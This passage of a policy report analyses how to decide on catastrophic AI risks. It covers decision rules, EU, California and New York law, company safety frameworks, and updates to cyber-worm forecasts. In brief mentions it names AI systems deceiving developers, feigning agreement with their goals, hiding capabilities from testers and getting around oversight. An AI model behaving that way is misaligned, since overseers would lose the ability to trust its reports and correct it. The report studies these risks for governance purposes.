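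Halstead and Righetti also leave the acceptable level of risk to future work. They write that threat modelling can estimate how risky a capability is but cannot determine whether that risk is unacceptable. Anyone who wants to base a decision on their estimate therefore needs a rule for doing so, and there are three main candidates.

### Comparing expected values

An expected-value comparison favours a measure if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs:

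L₀ − L₁ > C

Here L₀ is the expected harm without the measure, L₁ is the expected harm with it, and C is its cost, including lost benefits. If guarded access would prevent a fifth of the marginal worm damage, and that damage is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, the measure would save between $200 million and $2 billion a year. Anywhere in that range, it would be worth adopting at a cost of $100 million a year but not at $5 billion. At $1 billion, it would depend on the actual saving.

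The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of break-even analysis when regulators can estimate the range of a quantity but not which values in that range are more likely. The method can produce a firm decision from very rough estimates. In the worm case, it still needs a cost estimate, which nobody has made.

The comparison becomes much less useful when the possible loss is enormous. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) liken it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance still means 8,000. Counting all the people who might live in the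 future makes these numbers far larger. The calculation can then justify almost any restriction on AI, even though the probability behind it may be little more than a guess.

A proponent of expected value can reply that the restriction might also carry a small chance of catastrophe, for example by leaving defenders without a tool they need or by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The calculation has to include those chances too. Including them removes the automatic case for restriction, but the result is then the difference between two guessed probabilities, each multiplied by a huge number, and could easily favour either side.

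### Guarding against the worst case

Some decision rules need no probabilities. The best known is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Sunstein describes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which nobody knows the odds. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Applying maximin leads to B, which most people would also choose.

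In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued on three grounds that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off measures that have immediate costs but much later benefits. And in some situations people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, which is called Knightian uncertainty. In his 2024 article, Sunstein asks whether AI is such a case and suggests that nobody has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

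The philosopher John Rawls set out three conditions under which maximin is most plausible: the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about anything gained beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. For AI, much depends on the condition about gains. It roughly holds when a developer protects its model weights from theft, since the developer gives up little, but not when a society bans advanced AI and gives up what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

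Economists have objected that only someone with an unlimited fear of loss would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this criticism assumes the chooser knows the probabilities. Maximin would be absurd if the chooser knew that the safe-looking option was very likely to end badly and the other almost certain to end well, but the rule is not meant for that situation. He takes more seriously the point that complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often say something like "above 1% but below 5%". That is true of worms, which have at least a short historical record.

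The main objection is that precautions have worst cases too. Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, an earlier article by Sunstein, argues that a strong precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". In the worm survey, the worst case under open release is a worm that does perhaps $150 billion of damage. The worst case under guarded access is the same worm if respondents are right that someone could steal a guarded model. Early access also has the same worst case, because it ends in open release. Maximin therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three. The reason to prefer guarded access is that the worst case is less likely under it, but maximin was supposed to make judgements of likelihood unnecessary.

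Sunstein replies by limiting the maximin rule. He would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin, regulators would have to ban it, but he thinks they could reasonably decline to. They can make this rough comparison without probabilities if they can judge the size of each outcome. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) had already concluded that the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive under a few conditions. There is still a good argument for taking precautions against terrible outcomes when people lose little by doing so, but few people would dispute it.

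### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties action to something testers can observe. In Karnofsky's formulation, a developer promises to have certain precautions ready for any model that shows a dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development until they are ready. His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. If a model could advise a malicious person with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing such a weapon, then determined users must reliably fail to get that advice and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

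People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can both sign the commitment. The doubters expect it to require little of them beyond the tests. This is an advantage over the other two rules, because people can agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast. The commitment also gives testers a clear question to answer and companies a date to plan for. Karnofsky suggests acting when a model comes near the threshold, since tests may miss what users can later get it to do.

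Testers can never fully rule out that a model has the capability, though. The companies that signed such commitments also did so voluntarily, and Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, does not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He accepts "escape clauses" that release a company from its promise if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. A careful company may lose its lead without such a clause, but the clause may also end the promise when competition is greatest.

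Companies may also change the commitment as the threshold approaches. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines what people would have written in 2020, with plausible triggers for a pause such as an AI that appeared to deceive people or to feign agreement with its developers' goals. The post argues that companies should now pause because models have met or nearly met all the triggers it lists. An obvious weakness is that its author chose the triggers after knowing the results, and no company had agreed to them. But actual written commitments have changed too. The OpenAI policy that Karnofsky described in 2024 allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. When OpenAI's Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026, a later version of the policy called for stronger safeguards. The two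 versions define and measure risk differently, so this does not prove that OpenAI broke a promise, but people who relied on the earlier wording might have expected a pause.

Karnofsky responds to such problems by arguing that early commitments are experiments governments can learn from before they write enforceable rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as described in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the number of companies with published voluntary safety frameworks doubled in a year, but real-world evidence of the frameworks' effectiveness "remains limited".

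An if-then commitment still requires someone to judge risks and costs when choosing the trigger and the response. Karnofsky says that whether a commitment is wise depends on the specific risks, and he assumes for his example that the benefits exceed the costs. He adds that a risk might be large enough to justify guarding a company's own model but not giving up the benefits of open models. The developer weighs these options before the capability arrives, when there may be less pressure to release.

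### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk (human extinction) from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

Forecasters cannot estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does with crashes, because no past event resembles it. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

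A forecaster can also calculate from a well-tested theory. Scientists do this for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones occur. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and judged them to be speculation that anyone might offer.

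A good track record would not help much, because a forecaster can do well on ordinary questions and still greatly overestimate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They also suspect that selection raises the average estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already think an AI catastrophe is likely may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

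Their conclusion is partly about political legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom, for example by banning open models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject, and a guess does not meet that standard. They do not object to forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, or to companies using risk estimates privately. They want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

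The usual reply is that judgement without numbers has the same faults and gets less scrutiny. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has also made an estimate without past cases or a theory, and nobody can tell whether the word means one in a thousand or one in a billion. With numbers, people can see how much they disagree, ask what evidence would change each other's minds, and notice if someone's estimate changes. Halstead and Righetti defend their worm estimates similarly. They admit numbers can make an estimate look more precise than it is, but think explicit assumptions and rough magnitudes are better than qualitative judgement alone.

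Narayanan and Kapoor's own position is open to this reply. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that it is hard to see how they can know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. The same reader asked why a good policy must work if the risk is negligible but need not work if it is high.

The reply supports writing estimates down, but doing so does not make them accurate, and officials may give a published 3% more weight than it deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like this cannot justify a costly policy by itself. Their argument is weaker if they treat the lack of a reliable number as a reason to leave policy unchanged, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess.

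### Which scenarios the arguments reach

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against scenarios of extinction than against worms. Analysts have at least a few past worms to estimate from, and a new attack would let them check their forecasts. The three rules for acting differ in the same way:

| Scenario | Expected value | Worst-case precaution | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
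| Worm | Usable with wide ranges | Adds little, since some probabilities have a basis | Suitable, because testers can look for the main capability |
| Attack on the grid | Analysts can estimate the damage better than the probability | Supports cheap measures such as keeping spare parts | Less suitable, because no single skill is the bottleneck |
| AI failure inside a utility | Usable once operators have failure records | Supports keeping staff who can work by hand | Less suitable, because the harm depends on how many operators share a system |
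| Sudden loss of control | Unreliable, because the probability is a guess | Supports cheap precautions but not a ban | Suitable only if the model does not hide the capability from testers |
| Gradual loss of control | Unreliable | Unclear, because avoiding it may mean giving up large gains | Unsuitable, because no single capability marks the danger |

Karnofsky himself says that if-then commitments suit a few distinct catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small events. None of the three rules works well for a gradual loss of control. Governments can still watch for signs of it, such as falling wages or fewer decisions made by people, and respond as they appear.

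### Absolute and probabilistic limits

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all five combine firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else, and they propose the same for AI. A nuclear plant's designers, for example, must show that it can withstand a fixed list of accidents, however unlikely. They also estimate the yearly chance of serious reactor damage from all causes, including combinations of failures not on the list.

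A probabilistic limit for AI might cap how much a model adds to the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm attack. In the worm survey, the capability raised the median superforecaster's estimate by about 10 percentage points and the median expert's by about 29. Both increases would rule out an open release without safeguards if the limit were one point, but only the experts' would if it were 20. So regulators can sometimes apply a limit even when the estimates differ threefold. Jackson and colleagues proposed their Bayesian networks for limits of this kind.

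An absolute limit is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can show that a reactor vessel will hold at a given pressure, but nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will never behave in a certain way. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for new kinds of AI that developers could prove safe. Until those exist, an absolute limit is easier to apply to a developer's actions than to a model's behavior. For example, a rule could forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model that passes a given test of weapons knowledge. A company can be certain that it has obeyed such a rule, though it cannot rule out theft of the weights.

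A scenario also cannot settle which outcomes deserve an absolute limit. If the list of such outcomes is long, developers could release almost nothing, because almost any capable model could conceivably lead to disaster. Rawls's conditions can help keep the list short, since an absolute limit is easiest to defend where the outcome is intolerable, the probability is unknown and people lose little by obeying. Stopping a public chatbot from helping novices make weapons of mass destruction probably meets these conditions. A ban on every model that can find software flaws fails the last condition, because defenders need such models too.

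## Where laws and companies rely on scenarios

The European Union explicitly asks AI companies for catastrophe scenarios. California and New York ask only for an assessment of catastrophic risk and let each company decide how to make one. In all three places, the company also decides how much risk is acceptable, so its safety policy matters about as much as the law.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models create "systemic risk". It presumes that a model creates such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, and companies may meet them in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

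The scenario duties are in the Code's chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that follows the chapter goes from scenario to release decision in five steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.
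2. It writes "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, in a suitable number and level of detail (Measure 2.2).
3. It models each risk, building on the scenarios and using "at least state-of-the-art" methods (Measure 3.3).
4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it is.

The chapter's glossary is little help in deciding what counts as a scenario. It defines the term as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which could describe anything from a paragraph of prose to a full fault tree.

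The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that companies accept as the best available. A company therefore has to do better than the standard it shares with its rivals, but Measure 3.3 gives no example of a modelling method that would qualify, whereas the measure on testing models gives eight examples of suitable tests. Supporters of control-loop analysis, Bayesian networks and SaferAI's six-step method could each claim that their method is at the forefront. Without a fixed list, regulators will find it hard to show that a company's method falls short, although such a list would probably have gone out of date quickly.

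The Code also uses "risk modelling" narrowly, to cover only the pathways from the model to the harm. Companies assess likelihood and damage in the next step, and may express them in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", without giving numbers.

The final decision must take the scenarios and estimates into account, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give them. For the four compulsory risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional, so test results could count for much more than the estimates. Scenarios have more influence if the company also uses them to choose the tests and tiers. The company must explain to the EU's AI Office why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

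The chapter is much more specific about model theft. Companies must protect their models against, among others, a group roughly as capable as ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. It resembles the class of hacker teams in the worm survey. A model is exempt from the security duties if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because stealing it would then add little risk.

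Before releasing a model, a company sends the AI Office a report with the results of its risk modelling, its estimates and its assumptions about how people will use the model. But it has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive material. Outside researchers may therefore never see the scenarios, even when a release decision depended on them.

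These duties have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026. It can request information, access to models and recalls. How much it can do depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Without that knowledge, officials would struggle to judge whether a company's modelling is state of the art.

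### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

According to the copy of the law in AGORA, these large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and decide whether to release a model. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of such models. The summary must cover the possibility that a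 model gets around their oversight.

A company can hardly carry out these duties without a scenario, although the duties don't use the word. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks of a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things. To decide whether a risk qualifies, someone has to imagine the incident and work out how the model would contribute.

SB 53 also settles part of the argument about baselines by excluding risks from information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. A company can therefore cite a textbook or a public website, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that a risk is excluded. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out an attack itself.

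New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same size limits and almost the same list of subjects for the published framework, although companies must describe their approach "in detail". The main difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by the companies it oversees. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with that office.

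| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Companies whose models create systemic risk | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Scenarios required | Yes, for companies that follow the Code | Not by name | Not by name |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same |
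| Consequences of a breach | May include a recall of the model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state has been preparing to enforce it. In September, Spangler (2026) reported on the staffing of the state's AI oversight office in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The oversight office has also opened registration for large developers.

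Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All of these state laws could face federal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Both California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may matter more than the money. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that helps more than 10% of novices complete a dangerous task,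 and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". The attorney general could check the first promise against the company's own results, but would probably struggle to show that the second had been broken.

### From scenario to decision

The framework that Meta published in February 2025 makes the path from scenario to decision unusually easy to follow. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as an automated break-in, from start to finish, to a large company's well-protected network. Its staff and outside experts then hold workshops to work out threat scenarios, accounts of how somebody could bring about each outcome. Finally, Meta asks whether a given model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios, meaning that an attacker could carry it out with the model but not without it. There are three possible answers:

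- If the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough, Meta stops development.
- If the model would give significant help but not enough to carry out a scenario, Meta does not release it.
- If the model would give no significant help, Meta can release it with suitable safeguards.

An outsider can see which scenario a decision depends on and argue that the scenario is unrealistic or that the list omits another. But the framework lists scenarios without giving their probabilities.

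The word "uniquely" also makes the threshold hard to meet. In the worm survey, the median superforecaster thought that widely available AI help would triple the chance of a $10 billion attack. States have launched such a worm without AI, so on a strict reading, a model that gave this help would not uniquely enable the attack. Meta would then have to treat the tripled risk as "significant help", which would still block the model's release but not its further development.

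Other companies use similar reasoning but publish less of it. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes tracing the main ways a model could cause severe harm and setting "critical capability levels" at the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in them. The framework lists the levels but not the full pathways. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its staff to map the most likely and most damaging threat models before concluding that a model was below a threshold. This mapping covered possible attackers, their routes and the bottlenecks they would face. The policy itself contained only short descriptions of the thresholds.

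| Framework (2025 versions) | What readers see of the scenarios | Cyber risk | What reaching a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outcomes and threat scenarios | Included | No release, or a halt to development |
| OpenAI | A short description of the risk tied to each threshold | Included, with two levels | Safeguards before release and, at the higher level, during development |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels | Included | Stronger security, and a case for safety before release |
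| Anthropic | Capability thresholds | Under watch, without a formal threshold | Stronger security and limits on misuse |

The companies also disagree about which harms belong in a framework. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation, while OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. The EU Code requires companies that follow it to cover all of these harms and to set measurable tiers for cyberattacks. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, although its framework relied on scenarios more openly than those of the companies that signed.

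A company can act on a risk without a formal threshold for it. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risk in 2025, yet it limited the release of Claude Mythos in 2026. A threshold makes a company's actions more predictable, because other people can tell in advance what the company has promised to do. This predictability is limited, since companies often revise the documents that set the thresholds.

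### SaferAI's grades

In December 2025, SaferAI, the group behind the nine quantitative cyber models, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The criteria fall into four groups. To score well on identifying risks, a company has to classify the known ones, search for unknown ones and model how each could lead to harm. For risk analysis, it has to state the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept, then use risk modelling to choose thresholds and safeguards that keep the risk within that limit. The other two groups cover the safeguards and who makes the decisions.

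Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could triple the overall median score, to 54%, by adopting one another's best practices. This would help least with risk analysis, where the best practices combined score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still be under development. On this reading, companies are weakest at the step where they should turn scenarios into thresholds.

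Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks, so their scenarios tend to cover categories that everyone already worries about. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry.

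These grades come from an interested party. The benchmark is a risk management framework that Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a co-author of the grading, had proposed with others. Another co-author, Malcolm Murray, led the work on SaferAI's own method for putting numbers on scenarios. A company that reasons carefully about its scenarios but rejects numerical limits as false precision loses marks. A score of 34% therefore means that a framework has about a third of what SaferAI looks for, and it is a poor guide to how safe the company is.

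Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that a company's documents may not match its practice. They also published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disputes a score can point to the relevant passage. Some of their criticisms hold under any benchmark. For example, if a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, nobody can predict whether the company will pause.

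### Planning for the day after

Companies also use scenarios to prepare for political backlash. In an October Axios article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, to cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water, and they expected the public to turn on the companies and their leaders. Many industry insiders told Axios they believed a major event would come within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027.

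The report is good evidence that the companies are preparing. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" but denied treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The report is also evidence that people inside the industry are worried. Their worry deserves some weight because they may have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they are less likely to have special knowledge of who would attack a water system or how quickly engineers could restore it.

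As a forecast, it is very weak. Curi does not name the insiders, say how many there were or give their probabilities. Nobody defined a "major event" either, so the term could cover both an attack that closes one bank's website for an afternoon and one that leaves a region without power for a week. The worm survey at least specified a year and an amount in billions of dollars for respondents to consider.

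The recent attack that Curi cites is also a poor match. A hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. This shows that one person with AI tools can do real damage, but stolen data is a far less severe harm than a country being unable to use its banks.

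Similar warnings had already appeared, but they add less evidence than they seem to. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter in August saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of the insiders in the October report may work for those companies. In September, Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026), a newsletter for executives, told readers to plan for a disaster within 18 months. An outlet that already expects a catastrophe may be quicker to report that others do. The three warnings came within six weeks and could largely reflect one set of conversations.

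Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade complains that frightening arguments help AI companies recruit, and others suspect more broadly that these companies gain from dramatic scenarios. A product that could bring down a power grid sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Fear of AI attacks also creates a market for AI defences, which Curi reports most cybersecurity professionals see as the only answer to the misuse of open-weight models. The planning for these scenarios gives the suspicion some support. According to Curi, it is mainly a race to educate members of Congress. Executives think regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster.

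The companies' defenders can reply that the same scenarios support rules that burden the companies. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The proposals Curi lists include a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and either would cost the leading companies far more than a good sales pitch could earn them. A company that cared only about sales would have little reason to tell politicians that its technology might soon cut off the water supply.

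This is a good answer to the claim that the scenarios are only advertising, but a weaker answer to the claim that companies use them to get the rules they prefer. A company that must publish a framework of its own design is much less restricted than one that must pause. A company could make its warnings more credible by supporting a rule that would seriously constrain it, or by publishing its scenarios in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. The "day after" exercises are private, so outsiders can't check which steps the companies assume or whether those steps are realistic.

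## How scenarios are corrected by evidence

Outsiders cannot correct the companies' private "day after" scenarios because they cannot see the underlying assumptions. Halstead and Righetti published the assumptions behind their worm scenario, and one of the forecasts in their first survey looked badly out of date less than a year later.

### From assumption to safeguard

In 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and risk modelling discussed how to keep risk models up to date. One proposal was a register that lists each assumption in a model, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. When a new test result or attack report arrives, the people who maintain the model can look up which assumptions it threatens. A full correction takes five steps:

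| Step | In the worm scenario | Who does it now | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions | Moderately skilled hackers cannot yet make elite exploits with AI | Researchers, and companies mostly in private | Outsiders see few of the companies' assumptions |
| Choose an observable sign for each | A study in which a quarter of such hackers succeed within three months | The same people | Some assumptions, such as willingness to attack, have no obvious sign |
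| Report tests and incidents | Results for new models, and any worm attacks | Developers and outside testers | Incident records seldom mention AI's part |
| Revise the estimate | The expected date and the yearly damage | The original authors, if they have time and money | Nobody has a duty to do it |
| Change the safeguards | Restrict access to models, speed up patching | Companies and governments | A revised estimate does not oblige them to act |

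The workshop did not agree on how often to revise a risk model. Most participants thought that a fixed timetable was not enough, and that a model should also be revised after events such as the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign or the failure of a core assumption. Participants also feared that risk modelling and AI testing have too few resources to keep up.

Researchers have paid less attention to this part of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews unsolved problems at every stage from planning to reducing risk. It leaves out monitoring, review and reporting to keep the review manageable, although most risk management standards include them.

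### A forecast overtaken within a year

In the summary of Halstead and Righetti's report, the median forecast for when the key capability will arrive is 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. A later section gives 2032 and 2030, which it attributes to the survey's first wave in July and August 2025. Both sets of forecasts put the capability's arrival at about 2030.

At that time, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This was still true in early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser but produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, produced working exploits 181 times from the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti then wrote that the forecasts "now appear conservative", meaning the predicted dates were probably too late.

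They did not think Mythos had met their condition, however, mainly because their scenario requires a model that hackers can use without safeguards. Anthropic had initially given Mythos to roughly 150 vetted organisations, and Claude Fable, the version it released to the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Halstead and Righetti also noted that no single published result met all their criteria for an elite exploit, and that the results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. Even so, they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight Mythos-level model without safeguards would meet the condition.

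Such a model was probably only months away. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's estimate for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on hacking tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. At that lag, an open model would match April's Mythos preview in October or November. The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for AI abilities in general, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May.

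The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the same gap with its own tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published in November. Kimi matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new "cyber ranges", simulated networks for testing how far a model can carry an attack, and was the first open-weight model to do so. AISI points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

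Halstead and Righetti's main reason for thinking their condition unmet has therefore largely disappeared. The condition may still be unmet, because it concerns what moderately skilled people can make with a model's help, and the ranges measure what a model can do. To settle the question, someone would have to watch such people work with a model for three months, and the answer would still be rough. If five of 20 participants succeeded, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

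The survey's damage estimates need less correction than its dates, because respondents estimated damage on the assumption that the capability had already arrived. Its comparison of release policies is more outdated, because respondents assumed that users could reach the most capable models only through the developers' servers. Now that users can download Kimi, the answers about guarded access no longer describe what a company would achieve by guarding its model. Nobody can score the panel's damage forecasts for 2026 either, because AI improved but no one had demonstrated the capability by the end of 2025.

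Companies and governments changed their precautions without waiting for new damage estimates. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its test results. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action. In the newsletter's interpretation, the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users, so organisations had to prepare. Acting quickly mattered more than estimating the damage precisely, because faster patching would be worthwhile at almost any plausible level of worm damage.

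### Where incident reports go

Laws on frontier AI now require developers to report some incidents. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies also promised to share alerts by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Channel | What to report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
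| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents that involve the company's model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by loss of control or by tampering with or theft of model weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
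| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Paris Call | Serious incidents | Shared alerts | No deadline |

The EU deadlines apply to a first report from companies that follow the Code. These companies must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

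None of these deadlines would help stop a fast worm. WannaCry spread for only about seven hours before its accidental kill switch halted it. The reports are more useful for learning what went wrong, which depends more on their coverage than on their speed.

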